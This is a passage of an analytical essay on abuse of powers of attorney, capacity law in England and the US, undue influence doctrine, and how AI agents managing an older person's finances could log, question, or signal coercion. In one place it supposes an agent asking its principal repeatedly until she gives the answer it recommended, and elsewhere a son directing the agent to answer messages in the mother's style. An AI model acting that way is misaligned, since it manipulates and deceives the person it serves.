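The number of abusers is also uncertain. Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues (2017), who studied financial abuse in England, note that victims who lack capacity may not know it is happening or be able to report it. According to AARP's *Elder Abuse*, some US protective services can act only on physical abuse, so they would not record financial abuse. It is also unclear how cases entered Bolkan and colleagues' sample. An earlier summary of the project, *Preliminary Findings on Family Perpetrators as Designated Surrogate Decision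 Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2019), describes 450 cases of abuse by attorneys-in-fact, payees and guardians, and mentions no other perpetrators. If caseworkers were specifically looking for abuse by surrogates, the 47% would overstate surrogates' share of confirmed abuse.

National US figures do not show how often valid powers of attorney are abused. APS TARC, the federal resource centre for adult protective services, lists financial exploitation as the second most frequent allegation, after self-neglect. But the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Data Report 2023* sorts perpetrators by age and kinship, not by whether they held a power of attorney. Crime statistics underestimate elder abuse and lack detail, according to *Assessment of Administrative Data on Elder Abuse, Mistreatment, and Neglect* (Mallik-Kane, Zweig and colleagues, 2021). The US Department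 of Justice (2025) counted over 280 enforcement actions against over 600 defendants for elder fraud and abuse, but those totals combine transnational fraudsters with domestic offenders.

*Perpetrator Demographics Associated with Adult Protective Services—Confirmed Financial Exploitation Cases* (Enzler, Reyes-Ortiz and Burnett, 2019) compares confirmed and unconfirmed reports in a statewide set of over 16,000. The odds of confirmation were 1.75 times as high if the accused was a son, 1.61 times for a daughter and 2.72 times for a grandchild. These figures describe how often accusations were confirmed, not how likely a grandchild is to steal, and they cover every kind of financial exploitation rather than abuse of powers of attorney alone.

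Lawyers see less of the problem. Whitton cites one national survey in which 53% of respondents had encountered fewer than five incidents, and another in which 62% thought that misuse occurred in 1% or less of the cases they knew about. But lawyers mostly know about powers of attorney that lawyers drew up, and Whitton adds that nobody had studied whether abuse is more common when people sign without legal advice.

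England and Wales come closest to having a total against which to measure abuse, because a lasting power of attorney takes effect there only after the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has registered it. The *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts the register at 10,620,245 powers. During the year the office received 13,183 concerns, 17% more than the year before, and accepted 3,645 for investigation. That is about three investigations for every 10,000 registered powers, but it is not a rate of abuse, because many registered powers are not yet in use and some of the investigations are into deputies, whom courts appoint. The office also would not investigate a theft discovered after the principal's death, because its oversight ends then.

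It closed 2,982 investigations that year. 13% led to action in the Court of Protection, 5% ended in an alternative such as asking for revised accounts later, and 82% needed no further action. The 82% includes cases that the investigation itself put right as well as cases with no evidence of wrongdoing. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, or about nine months, against a target of 70. In that time, a thief could take $45,000 at the $5,000 monthly limit that the 78-year-old set for her AI agent.

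### Duties, express grants and the courts

NCCUSL's drafters generally required banks and others to accept a notarised power of attorney, and in exchange did not require them to investigate the attorney-in-fact. Protection against abuse comes instead from the attorney-in-fact's duties, limits on the most dangerous powers, and the courts. Whitton presents this arrangement as a way to reduce abuse while keeping powers of attorney cheap, flexible and private.

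Section 114 requires an attorney-in-fact to act in good faith, within the scope of the grant, and in line with the principal's reasonable expectations "to the extent actually known", or otherwise in the principal's best interest. The document cannot remove these duties, but it can waive the duties to act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest and keep a record of every receipt, payment and transaction. A son who supplies the form could therefore supply one that excuses him from keeping records.

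The duty of loyalty under the Act allows an attorney-in-fact to benefit from actions taken in the principal's interest. A daughter who uses her power of attorney to pay for a new roof on the house she will inherit has done nothing wrong if the roof was in her mother's interest. This rule is sensible because most attorneys-in-fact are relatives who expect to inherit or who already own property jointly with the principal, but it means that a benefit to the attorney-in-fact is not in itself evidence of abuse.

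Unless the document provides otherwise, the son has to disclose his records only to the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary acting for her, a protective agency, a court or, after her death, whoever represents or succeeds to her estate. His sister is not on that list while their mother is alive. She can go to court under section 116, as can the principal's spouse, parents, other descendants and likely heirs, her caregivers, anyone else with "sufficient interest" in her welfare, and a bank that has been asked to accept the power. According to the official comment, in many circumstances this may be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal. If the mother still has capacity, she can have the case dismissed, which protects her from unwanted interference. But the sister won't pay for a lawsuit without some reason to suspect her brother, and she can't demand the records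 that might give her one.

Section 201 restricts the powers most useful to an abuser. An attorney-in-fact may make gifts, create or change a trust, change who inherits an account or delegate the authority to someone else only if the document expressly grants that power. Ashfords' *OPG's updated guidance on gifts by attorneys* explains that English law similarly gives attorneys-in-fact no general power to make gifts. By default, the American rule also bars an attorney-in-fact from using such powers for personal benefit, but it leaves a large gap by exempting the principal's spouse, ancestors and descendants. A son with an express power to make gifts may therefore make one to himself, subject to his other duties and to default limits on the amount.

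Appointing two children is not much of a check, since each may act alone unless the document requires them to agree. Requiring agreement risks deadlock. Whitton considers naming a separate monitor instead, but argues that most people struggle to find one trustworthy person, and that anyone fit to be the monitor would probably be their first choice as attorney-in-fact.

There is very little evidence on whether these safeguards reduce abuse. None of the studies above compares abuse before and after a state adopted them, or between states with different rules. Whitton is equally sceptical of stronger measures, such as a proposal by Carolyn Dessin, another law professor, that attorneys-in-fact register with a court and file accounts once the principal loses capacity. A court could not judge the accounts without a full inventory of the principal's property. The family might first need the incapacity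 hearing that the power of attorney was meant to avoid. An abuser could also fail to file, and nobody might be close enough to the principal to notice.

England's register does not resolve Whitton's disagreement with Crittenden and colleagues. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG SCIE Webinar September 2025* (2025), anyone can search it to find out whether a person has an attorney-in-fact and can then report a concern. A rise in reported concerns could mean more abuse, more powers of attorney or more people who know where to complain.

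In one case in the Office of the Public Guardian's annual report, a local authority reported that attorneys-in-fact were neglecting a principal's care and making large gifts from the principal's funds. They failed to provide accounts, so investigators obtained evidence from the financial institutions and found the principal in debt. The court revoked both powers of attorney. The case suggests that a duty to account can fail because attorneys ignore it, and that it helps to have outsiders who notice abuse and records that the attorneys do not control.

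### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent could keep records of that kind without having an inheritance to gain or a family grievance. But it obeys whoever controls the account, and a son with a general power of attorney has a strong claim to that control because he may make contracts for his mother and read her messages. If he gained control, every request for confirmation would go to him. He could tell the agent to sell her shares, move the proceeds and answer his sister's emails in their mother's usual style.

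The same AI agent could log each instruction, who gave it and the reason given, and send a copy to someone the principal chose while she was well. This fits the Act, whose drafters wanted a principal with capacity to control who sees her finances. It also avoids some of Whitton's objections to court accountings, because copying costs almost nothing, needs no court inventory and can begin on the first day, without a finding of incapacity. The shortage of trustworthy people would matter less too, since a nephew who couldn't manage her taxes could still notice a $9,000 payment to a car dealer. The most isolated people, though, may have no one to receive the copies.

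Copies also reduce her privacy, because the nephew could see from a full log which clinic she visits and which of her children she is quietly helping. She could limit the copies to gifts, new payees and payments over $1,000, but her son could then take $900 a week, or $46,800 a year, without triggering a copy. Adding monthly totals for each payee would reveal that pattern and still keep most of her daily life private.

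A complete log can also mislead. In another of the Office of the Public Guardian's cases, a care home served an eviction notice over unpaid fees, and the attorneys-in-fact had not handed over financial information. Investigators found no abuse. The decision whether to sell the principal's house had overwhelmed the attorneys-in-fact. Anyone reading a log of those months would have seen unpaid bills and might well have suspected theft, so an odd entry is a reason to ask questions before accusing anyone.

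The log is complete only for what passes through the AI agent. A son who knows about the copies can write a cheque or visit a branch instead, so the nephew would need the bank statements too. The son might also use his control of the account to remove the nephew. The provider could notify the nephew at once and delay such a change for 30 days, but the delay would also apply to a competent woman who wanted to remove her nephew because she was tired of his questions.

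A log of payments also can't show what she would have wanted. A $15,000 gift to one grandchild might be theft, or it might be what she would have done herself. Whitton found little evidence that principals discuss their expectations with the people they appoint. An AI agent could ask her while she is well and record, for example, that she wants to give her four grandchildren equal amounts each December. Her son would then find it hard to claim he didn't know her wishes, and under section 114 he must follow any reasonable expectations of hers that he knows of. The record would need to allow exceptions, because she might well have wanted to give more to a grandchild who fell ill.

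Designers could also adapt the rule in section 111 of the Act for an AI agent whose instructions come from a suspected abuser. The section requires an attorney-in-fact who actually knows that another attorney-in-fact is breaching a duty to tell the principal and, if she is incapacitated, to take reasonable steps to protect her. An attorney-in-fact has no duty to look for breaches. The rule does not bind software, so if an AI agent did not report a breach, any claim for the loss would have to be against the provider or the son.

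Section 201 carries over to AI agents better than the other safeguards because software can block an unauthorised gift, while a statute can only make it wrongful after the money has gone. An AI agent with general permission to manage her money could refuse to make gifts, change beneficiaries, add joint owners or pass on its authority unless she had separately allowed each one. This would stop her son only if adding a permission required something he does not control, such as a meeting with her lawyer, because he may already have her phone and password.

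## Judging whether a principal still has capacity

An AI agent that can block gifts or send copies of its log to a nephew needs to determine when its 78-year-old principal can no longer decide for herself. Her age and diagnosis are not enough to establish this legally, and most of what software can observe about her is only loosely related to her ability to make a particular decision.

### The four abilities

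In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test for capacity. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make it at the time. Making a decision requires the ability to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the choice.

Suppose the 78-year-old wants to pay the $4,000 deposit on her roof. She has to understand that the money will leave her savings and that the leak will probably get worse if she doesn't pay, because the relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice. She doesn't have to understand the roofer's contract as written if she can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. She needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, so forgetting the payment by evening doesn't show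 that she lacked capacity when she approved it. She can communicate her choice by talking, using sign language or any other means.

Weighing information is the hardest of these abilities to judge from outside. A principal might correctly repeat that a deposit is $4,000 and that she has $4,200 in savings, but be unable to connect either figure with a $900 tax bill due on Friday.

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that a principal has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to make a decision merely because it is unwise, or until they have taken all practicable steps to help her make it. The Act's explanatory notes suggest making sure she is somewhere comfortable, or involving an expert who can help her express her views. An AI agent could also help, for example by reading the terms aloud or splitting one complicated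 choice into two simple ones.

The rule about unwise decisions is especially important for software, which usually checks for problems by looking for unusual behaviour. If the principal gives $4,000 to a donkey sanctuary, the gift may be unusual and imprudent, but it is her money. An unusual gift can still be a good reason to ask her about it, because the Act only prevents people from treating the gift as sufficient proof that she lacks capacity.

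Institutions can also misuse the presumption of capacity. A House of Lords committee reported in 2014 that some people appeared to have done so deliberately to avoid taking responsibility for vulnerable adults, as Scott and Ruck Keene note in *Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (2021). The provider of an AI agent would be similarly tempted, since treating every tap on the screen as a decision made with capacity takes no effort.

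### The American definition

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act defines incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs for either of two reasons. The person may have an impaired ability to take in and evaluate information or to make or communicate decisions, even with the help of technology, or may be missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. A woman with a clear mind who cannot manage her affairs because she is stranded abroad would therefore be incapacitated under the American statute but not under the English one.

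The American definition concerns a person's affairs in general, while the English test concerns a single decision. The English approach suits an AI agent better, because it receives instructions one at a time. But American law also takes some account of differences between decisions. *Determination of Capacity*, a guide for US courts, describes an earlier uniform guardianship act as emphasising how a person functions, which can vary from one situation to another.

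American courts also need strong evidence before they take control of someone's finances. Justia's *2019 Revised Code of Washington* (2019) contains one state's version of the newer uniform guardianship act. A court may appoint a conservator to manage an adult's finances if the adult cannot do so even with supportive services, technological assistance or supported decision-making, which means help with making their own decisions. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", whereas English courts need only find that incapacity is more likely than not.

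Because both American texts refer to technology, the 78-year-old arguably isn't incapacitated under either if she can manage her money when her AI agent reads out her bills, reminds her what she has already paid and explains her choices. A provider that withdrew the service at the first sign of decline could therefore cause her to become incapacitated.

### Groceries in the morning, investments in the evening

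Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Simple guides Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of someone who cannot make complex financial decisions but can choose what to buy at the local shop. The 78-year-old might be in that position. When her AI agent proposes her usual $85 grocery order, she needs to know roughly what is in it, what it costs and when it will arrive. If she removes the cat food because the cat died in the spring, she is weighing the information well.

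Now suppose she asks the AI agent to sell a $60,000 bond fund and put the money into one company's shares. The fund pays her $250 a month, which she lives on. To have capacity for this decision, she would need to understand that this income would stop and that she could lose much of the $60,000, and to weigh both against a gain she might never need. An AI agent with a single setting for "has capacity" would either stop accepting her instructions about groceries or let the sale through.

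Her abilities may also change during the day, since many people with dementia become more confused towards evening. She might explain clearly at 10 a.m. why she wants to keep the fund, but believe at 7 p.m. that the monthly payment is her late husband's wages. The duty to help her decide is a reason to raise the sale again the next morning, and few investment changes are too urgent to wait until then. However, an AI agent that can choose when to ask could abuse this by asking repeatedly until she gives the answer it recommended.

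Some causes of incapacity are temporary, and the English Act covers these too. Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that infections, surgery and some medicines can cause, and it may come and go within a day. Sedatives and strong painkillers can cloud a person's judgment for hours. In mania, the elevated phase of bipolar disorder, people may spend heavily while remaining articulate and remembering every detail. They may be unable to weigh a decision, but software that checks for forgetfulness would miss this. Because these states usually pass, an AI agent should not assume that a principal who was confused in March is still confused in May.

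Scott and Ruck Keene describe two opposite errors that health and care professionals can make when a person's capacity fluctuates. They may wrongly decide that the person has capacity, accept a refusal of help and leave the person to come to serious harm. Or they may wrongly decide that the person lacks capacity and override a refusal that the person had the right to make. Scott and Ruck Keene recommend first checking whether the problem is temporary and could be solved with support. If the person's capacity does fluctuate, they suggest helping the person plan ahead. For example, a man with bipolar disorder could tell his AI agent while he is well to question any purchase over $500 that he makes after midnight.

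Courts sometimes plan ahead for periods when a person lacks capacity. LexisNexis' *Fluctuating capacity* (2025) describes a case about a deaf adult's care in which the Court of Protection made declarations in advance to cover such periods.

### Financial signs of decline

Dementia can affect people's finances years before a doctor diagnoses it. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, linked credit reports to records from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Their sample was 81,364 people who lived alone, of whom 27,302 were diagnosed with dementia between 1999 and 2018. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of the diagnosed group had a payment at least 30 days late, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. By the quarter after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. Low ("subprime")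 credit scores became more common in the diagnosed group than in the comparison group two and a half years before diagnosis, at 8.5% against 8.1%.

Late payments did not rise before diagnoses of arthritis or glaucoma, or before hip fractures. This makes it more likely that the pattern is due to failing memory and judgment rather than poor health in general.

In *The Financial Consequences of Undiagnosed Memory Disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 2.4 million people, including those who lived with a spouse or others. About 478,000 of them were diagnosed with dementia. The study compared changes in their credit records over time with changes among people who were never diagnosed. Six years before diagnosis, 7.6% of the dementia group had a late payment. The probability was 0.25 percentage points higher five years before diagnosis, 0.61 points higher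 two years before, and 0.99 to 1.8 points higher in the final year. Credit scores, which run from 280 to 850, were only 4 to 6 points lower in the final year.

These findings are convincing for large groups, but they are very weak evidence about any one person. Even in the quarter after diagnosis, about 92% of the people with dementia in Nicholas and colleagues' study had no late payment. If 3% of a bank's customers had dementia, then at the rates Nicholas and colleagues found for that quarter, a customer with a late payment would have a 3.4% chance of having dementia. The largest effect that Gresenz and colleagues found, 2.58 points in the six months after diagnosis, would raise the chance to about 4%.

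The signs also vary between groups. Three years before a dementia diagnosis, late payments had risen by 1.4 points among Black adults and 0.3 points among white adults. Many people pay late because they are short of money, so a detector based on late payments would probably raise disproportionately many false alarms about poorer customers. Gresenz and colleagues think credit data could help identify people at risk early, and machine learning on a full credit history might well do better than a single late payment. But it would still be predicting a diagnosis, and a woman with early dementia may be able to approve a payment to her roofer.

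### What an AI agent could notice

Missed payments are the best-studied warning sign, but a principal whose AI agent pays the bills no longer misses them, so the agent would have to look for other changes. PLANSPONSOR's *Dementia's Financial Toll*, which draws on work by the MIT AgeLab and AARP, lists financial mismanagement, new and harmful spending patterns, and greater susceptibility to scams among the losses that cognitive decline can cause. The agent might notice that the 78-year-old has ordered the same winter coat three times, or that she has begun to answer messages about prizes.

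Researchers are also studying whether speech, typing and phone use reveal cognitive decline. An AI agent that talks with its principal every day would have plenty of data on pauses, lost words and typing speed. But arthritis or a new phone can also slow typing, and a stroke can damage speech while leaving judgment intact. A model trained on native speakers might mistake a second-language speaker's hesitations for signs of decline.

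Watching someone carry out a task comes closer to the legal test, but it can also mislead. Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues (2026), in *When minimal assistance is not enough*, analysed videos of 40 older adults who had $20 to prepare a meal for guests. Each had to dress for outdoors, go to the shop, buy the food and cook it while an occupational therapist watched. The researchers counted critical errors, which could lead to danger or failure of the task, such as crossing a road without looking. Of the 19 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, 17 made at least one, as did 11 of the 21 with no diagnosis.

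Some of those 11 may have had an undiagnosed decline. Even so, an AI agent that took one serious mistake as evidence of incapacity would have flagged about half of the people in this study who had no diagnosis.

### How often an alarm would be right

As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 people use an AI agent and that 3% of them, or 300 people, lack financial capacity. If a detector has a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 240 of the 300 and misses 60. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 people who have capacity, or 485 people. About a third of its 725 alarms are therefore correct.

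A person the detector flags is twice as likely to have capacity as to lack it, despite the detector's accuracy rates of 80% and 95%. People with capacity outnumber those without it by more than thirty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Such an alarm would not meet the English standard of more likely than not, or the higher American standard of clear and convincing evidence.

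The detector's specificity may also be lower than 95%. Gresenz and colleagues cite two studies of how accurately Medicare claims, which include doctors' diagnoses, identify people with dementia. The studies found specificities of 88% and 89%. At 88%, the detector would wrongly flag 1,164 people who have capacity, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

Repeating the test can make the alarms much more reliable or much less so, depending on what the AI agent does with the results.

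| When the AI agent raises an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| After two positive tests, if errors are pure chance | 192 | 24 | 89% |
| After two positive tests, if half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 192 | 255 | 43% |
| After any positive result in twelve monthly tests, if errors are pure chance | 300 | 4,458 | 6% |

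If a competent woman failed the first test because she was tired or the television was on, she will probably pass the second. But if she failed because she stammers, she may fail every time, and repeating the same kind of test only makes the mistake look more certain. Requiring two failed tests also raises the number of people the detector misses from 60 to 108.

In the last row, an AI agent tests everyone monthly and reacts to any positive result. It finds nearly everyone who lacks capacity, but within a year it also flags 46% of the people who have it. Continuous monitoring would be even worse unless the designers set a much higher threshold for each alarm.

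Testing only older users would make a larger share of alarms correct. Nicholas and colleagues report that 14.7% of Americans over 70 have dementia. If 15% of users lacked financial capacity, about 74% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But it would still flag 425 competent people in every 10,000 users tested, all of them suspected partly because of their age. The English Act does not allow anyone to establish incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

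### From an alarm to an assessment

If a detector's alarms are wrong two times out of three, an alarm is enough reason to question someone about a decision, but not to take the decision away from them. Their answer also provides a different kind of evidence from running the same detector again. A stammer may cause a false alarm on both runs, but a woman who stammers can still explain why she wants to sell a bond fund.

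The therapists in Yaddaden and colleagues' study offer a useful model. They gave people just enough help to keep going, starting with indirect prompts and becoming more explicit only when those failed. Thirteen of the 40 people eventually needed much more direct help, and six of those thirteen had no diagnosis.

The AI agent could begin by asking what she hopes to gain by selling the bond fund. A good broker might ask anyone this, whereas asking her for today's date would be an insulting memory test. If her answer is unclear, the agent could explain that the $250 a month would stop and then ask her to describe the choice in her own words. If she cannot do this, it could suggest that she talk to a financial adviser, a doctor or a trusted contact, whom she has named in advance as someone the agent may consult. Sudden confusion calls for a faster referral than slow decline, because delirium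 may be a sign of an infection that needs treatment.

The AI agent should not itself decide that she lacks capacity, tell her bank that she lacks it, or hand control to her son. Those steps need a person who has spoken with her about the decision. According to Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily decisions, while harder ones may need a health professional such as a doctor. A relative who stands to gain is a poor judge of capacity in either case. The assessor should be qualified and independent if the decision is about a $60,000 investment, or if the finding would move authority to someone else.

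A modern language model could conduct much of the conversation in a capacity assessment, and might explain a bond fund more patiently and clearly than a hurried doctor. That is a serious reason to use AI agents to support people's decisions, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether someone has capacity. An AI agent on a phone may not know that the principal has a fever, that her hearing aid is out, or that her son is holding up written answers. The agent's provider might also gain from the result, by keeping a subscriber or avoiding a risky customer. Human assessors make mistakes too, but a family can question a named doctor about how she reached her opinion and ask a court to overrule her.

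An AI agent can still help an assessor by supplying examples. A doctor can discuss with the principal a record such as "Ordered the same coat on 3, 9 and 14 May, and did not recall the earlier orders", but not a decline score of 0.72. Official guidance on how much weight to give such records may take time. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* explains that the Mental Capacity Act's main Code of Practice, to which professionals must have regard, dates from 2007 and has not been updated since. In October 2025 the government announced a consultation to inform a new code, with no clear timetable.

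### The objection to watching at all

All of this requires monitoring her, which is a harm even if it never raises an alarm. Software can't detect that her typing has slowed without a record of how she typed before. A record of probable dementia could interest an insurer, a lender or an heir. If she knows that the AI agent counts her repeated questions, she may stop asking them and lose some of the help that kept her independent.

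The usual reply is that she can consent in advance and that her own device can run the analysis. While she is well, she could choose whether to allow monitoring, which signs it may use and who, if anyone, should be told about them. Her phone could compare this month's orders with last month's without sending her speech or typing to the provider, so the provider would have no file of unread inferences about its customers' minds.

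Consent is a good but partial answer. It means little if it is buried in the terms of service, so monitoring should be off until the principal turns it on, and she must be able to turn it off again. If the AI agent treated turning it off as a sign of lost capacity, she could not freely withdraw her consent. The presumption of capacity applies to this decision as much as to any other. Someone in real decline might turn off the monitoring just when it would have helped her. That risk comes with letting people decide for themselves, but she could reduce it by choosing, while well, to have a friend talk with her before the change takes effect.

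Keeping the analysis of a principal's capacity on her phone protects her from the company but not from the people around her. A son who knows her PIN could read a warning of "possible cognitive decline" and choose that time to ask her for money. It would be safer for the phone to ask her a question when a transaction seems odd, without keeping a score.

She could also refuse monitoring altogether and let the AI agent ask only about the current transaction. That requires no history of her speech or habits. It would miss a slow decline that shows only across many small purchases, but some people would reasonably prefer to take that risk.

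## Recognising coercion and undue influence

A 78-year-old who can clearly explain why she is selling a bond fund may still be selling it because her son has threatened her. Someone who tests only her understanding will miss the threat. Courts have dealt for centuries with consent given under pressure, and their most useful lesson for AI agents is how to protect someone without first finding out whether anyone is pressuring her.

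### Threats and misplaced trust

Duress is agreement obtained by threats or force. If a son says he will stop driving his mother to her dialysis appointments unless she sends him $4,000, he is threatening her. Undue influence also covers cases without threats, in which someone uses a person's trust or dependence to replace that person's judgment with their own. If the son has handled his mother's money since her husband died, he may get the $4,000 just by telling her that the payment is sensible.

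English judges developed the doctrine of undue influence because duress originally covered little beyond physical violence. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, took his central question, "how the intention was produced", from an 1807 case. The victim need not have lost money, although people rarely sue over deals that did them no harm.

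A transaction obtained by coercion or undue influence is usually voidable, so it stands until the victim chooses to set it aside, whereas a void transaction never has any legal effect. The law makes this distinction partly because a threatened person still makes a decision, even if all her options are bad, and she may later want to keep the deal. The distinction also protects outsiders. If she hands over her car under pressure and a stranger buys it in good faith before she objects, the stranger can usually keep it. But if the son physically presses her thumb against the phone's sensor, she has decided nothing, and American contract law treats the resulting agreement as void.

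If a son threatens his mother into having her AI agent pay him, the payment usually stands until she undoes it, perhaps by suing him. She can lose the right to undo it if she waits too long or confirms the payment once the pressure has ended.

### How courts infer pressure that nobody saw

Few people threaten or manipulate their relatives in front of witnesses, so courts often rely on two facts. The first is that the victim trusted the other person to manage her finances, or that he had gained some other ascendancy over her. The second is that the transaction calls for an explanation. If she proves both, he must produce evidence that he did not abuse his position.

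In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his children to mortgage their inheritance to pay his debts. The judge found no direct evidence of pressure, but ruled for the children because they were still partly under their father's control and knew little about business, and because their father did not come to court to explain himself.

Without the second fact, courts would have to suspect every birthday present. Under a test from the 1880s that Lord Nicholls kept, a gift needs explaining if it is too large to account for by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. A $50 cheque to the son who pays her bills needs no explanation, but a transfer of $60,000, most of her savings, does. He may have a good explanation, such as an extension to his house where she is going to live. Rida expects European courts to apply a similar test to deals that people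 make through AI agents, by asking whether one side gained a manifestly excessive advantage.

English courts presume influence in some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, so the victim need not prove it. They do not presume it in marriage, because generous gifts between spouses are normal. They do presume that parents influence their children, but Lord Nicholls did not mention an adult son's influence over an ageing mother, so a mother would probably have to prove that she relied on her son.

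An AI agent could often observe both facts, since it may know who has been managing her bills and who is about to receive the $60,000. But a court draws its inference only after hearing the son's side at trial. Before a payment, the same two facts justify making sure she has good advice, but not treating her son as a thief.

Arizona also shifts a burden of proof, but on the question of capacity. Under its section 14-5506, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, an attorney-in-fact who obtained a power of attorney by intimidation or deception can face prosecution and civil penalties. Intimidation includes threatening to deprive a vulnerable adult of food, shelter or necessary medicine. In a criminal case, the attorney-in-fact must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the principal had capacity when she signed. In a civil case, the same standard applies if the challenger shows that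 she was a vulnerable adult at the time. Otherwise, the attorney-in-fact need only show that she more likely than not had capacity. This rule doesn't help a woman who understood the document but signed because her son threatened to withhold her pills, since someone still has to prove the threat. If he made it by text message, an AI agent that manages her messages could at least preserve it.

### What a lender must do

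A bank that lends to a husband rarely knows how he got his wife's signature, but it can still lose its security if he got it improperly. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994), a wife signed a mortgage without reading it because her husband had falsely told her it was limited to £60,000. By the time the bank tried to enforce the mortgage, the overdraft had passed £154,000. The House of Lords let the bank recover only £60,000 from her share because it had been "on inquiry" and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure she understood the risk.

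*Etridge* made the trigger for these steps deliberately crude. A lender is put on inquiry whenever one spouse offers to guarantee the other's debts, even if nothing looks wrong. The same applies to unmarried couples if the lender knows about the relationship. Lord Nicholls expected the principle to extend to other relationships of trust, and an earlier court had already applied it to a junior employee who guaranteed her employer's overdraft. A joint loan to a couple does not put the lender on inquiry unless it knows that the money is really for one of them.

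The UK Supreme Court dealt with loans that are only partly for a couple's joint purposes in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards owned a £600,000 home outright and had £150,000 in savings when she met Nicholas Bishop, a builder. Within two years she had exchanged both for a house he was building, and the couple had mortgaged it heavily. The trial judge found that she had agreed to all of this under his undue influence. But the bank believed that the loan would mostly pay off an existing mortgage and buy the couple a home. The only disadvantage to her that it could see was that £39,500, just over 10% of the loan, would clear his car loan and credit cards.

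Three courts looked at the loan as a whole and decided that this was not enough to put the lender on inquiry. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and held that a lender is on inquiry if more than a trivial part of the loan pays one partner's debts. The Court of Appeal had rightly objected that a bank cannot easily tell who benefits from a car or a credit card, but a bank that is unsure can follow the standard procedure, which is not very burdensome.

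Under the procedure, the bank writes to the wife directly, tells her why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and asks her to choose one. It sends the solicitor the relevant figures, including the husband's existing debts, along with any facts that have made it suspicious. The solicitor meets her face to face without her husband, explains in plain language that she could lose her home, and makes clear that the decision is hers alone. The bank then waits for the solicitor's written confirmation. It does not have to find out whether the husband is pressuring his wife. Lord Nicholls thought that questions searching enough to reveal this would outrage many wives, cost a lot and still be inconclusive.

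The husband has to be absent because he may have misdescribed the loan, and his wife may not feel able to ask about it, or to refuse, while he is in the room. Her solicitor can still act for him too, provided there is no conflict of interest, because Lord Nicholls thought the benefit of a separate lawyer did not justify the cost.

Lord Bingham, another of the judges, expected these steps to eliminate nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. As Lord Nicholls pointed out, a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone's influence.

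### A procedure for an AI agent

*Etridge* sets a low threshold for giving someone advice and a much higher one for finding undue influence. An AI agent could do the same. If a son asks his mother to guarantee an $80,000 loan to his restaurant, with her house as security, the agent could suggest that she get advice without concluding that he has pressured her.

1. The AI agent reacts to the kind of transaction, not to suspicion. It treats every guarantee, and every gift or loan above a sum she has chosen, in the same way, so the procedure accuses nobody.
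2. It contacts her by a route her son does not control and asks whom she would like to advise her.
3. It gives the adviser the facts, including what the son already owes, what the house is worth and what she would have left. If he will not disclose his debts, she should know that before she decides. (Under *Etridge*, the loan could not go ahead.)
4. The adviser meets her in person and alone.
5. The AI agent waits for her own answer and then carries it out, even if the adviser thinks it unwise.

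The last step follows *Etridge* closely. There, the solicitor has no veto, but he should stop acting for his client when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

Software cannot do all of this. A phone can't check whether the son is standing in the doorway. A solicitor owes the wife a professional duty and she can claim damages for bad advice, whereas an AI agent owes her no such duty, and its provider's terms may exclude most liability. Software would also often fail to notice undue influence, but this is less of a disadvantage because Lord Nicholls doubted that solicitors could usefully investigate it either.

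The bank in *Etridge* also has leverage, because the husband does not get the loan until the meeting has taken place. An AI agent has none if the son can make his mother log in to her bank and send the money herself. A lawyer's fee is reasonable when a house is at stake but out of proportion to a $4,000 payment. For smaller sums, the AI agent could explain the risks itself at almost no cost, which would help if the son had misled his mother but not if he had frightened her.

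### Panic passwords

An AI agent that can't tell whether its principal is afraid could still give her a way to signal it. A panic password works like an ordinary password but secretly alerts the system that someone is forcing the user to enter it. Some burglar alarms have a panic code, so an owner who normally types 4271 to turn off the alarm can type 4217 if a burglar is standing behind her, which turns off the alarm and also calls the police. The 281 people surveyed for *The Password You Hope You Never Use* saw uses for such passwords in critical institutions and in personal accounts such as banking.

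A simple panic password is weak because criminals can read about it too. Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, assume an attacker who knows how the scheme works, watches what the victim types, and can make her log in again with a different code. In one of their examples, a cash machine dispenses marked banknotes when the panic code is entered. The robber makes the victim withdraw money twice, using a different code each time, so one of the two bundles must be genuine.

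Their solution is to lock the account whenever anyone enters two different codes within a set period, in either order. The lock must not depend on which code is the panic code, or the robber could work out which one it is. He can still make her write down both codes and then choose one at random, which gives him an even chance of choosing the real one. If she had nine panic codes, his chance would fall to one in ten, but she would have to remember ten codes.

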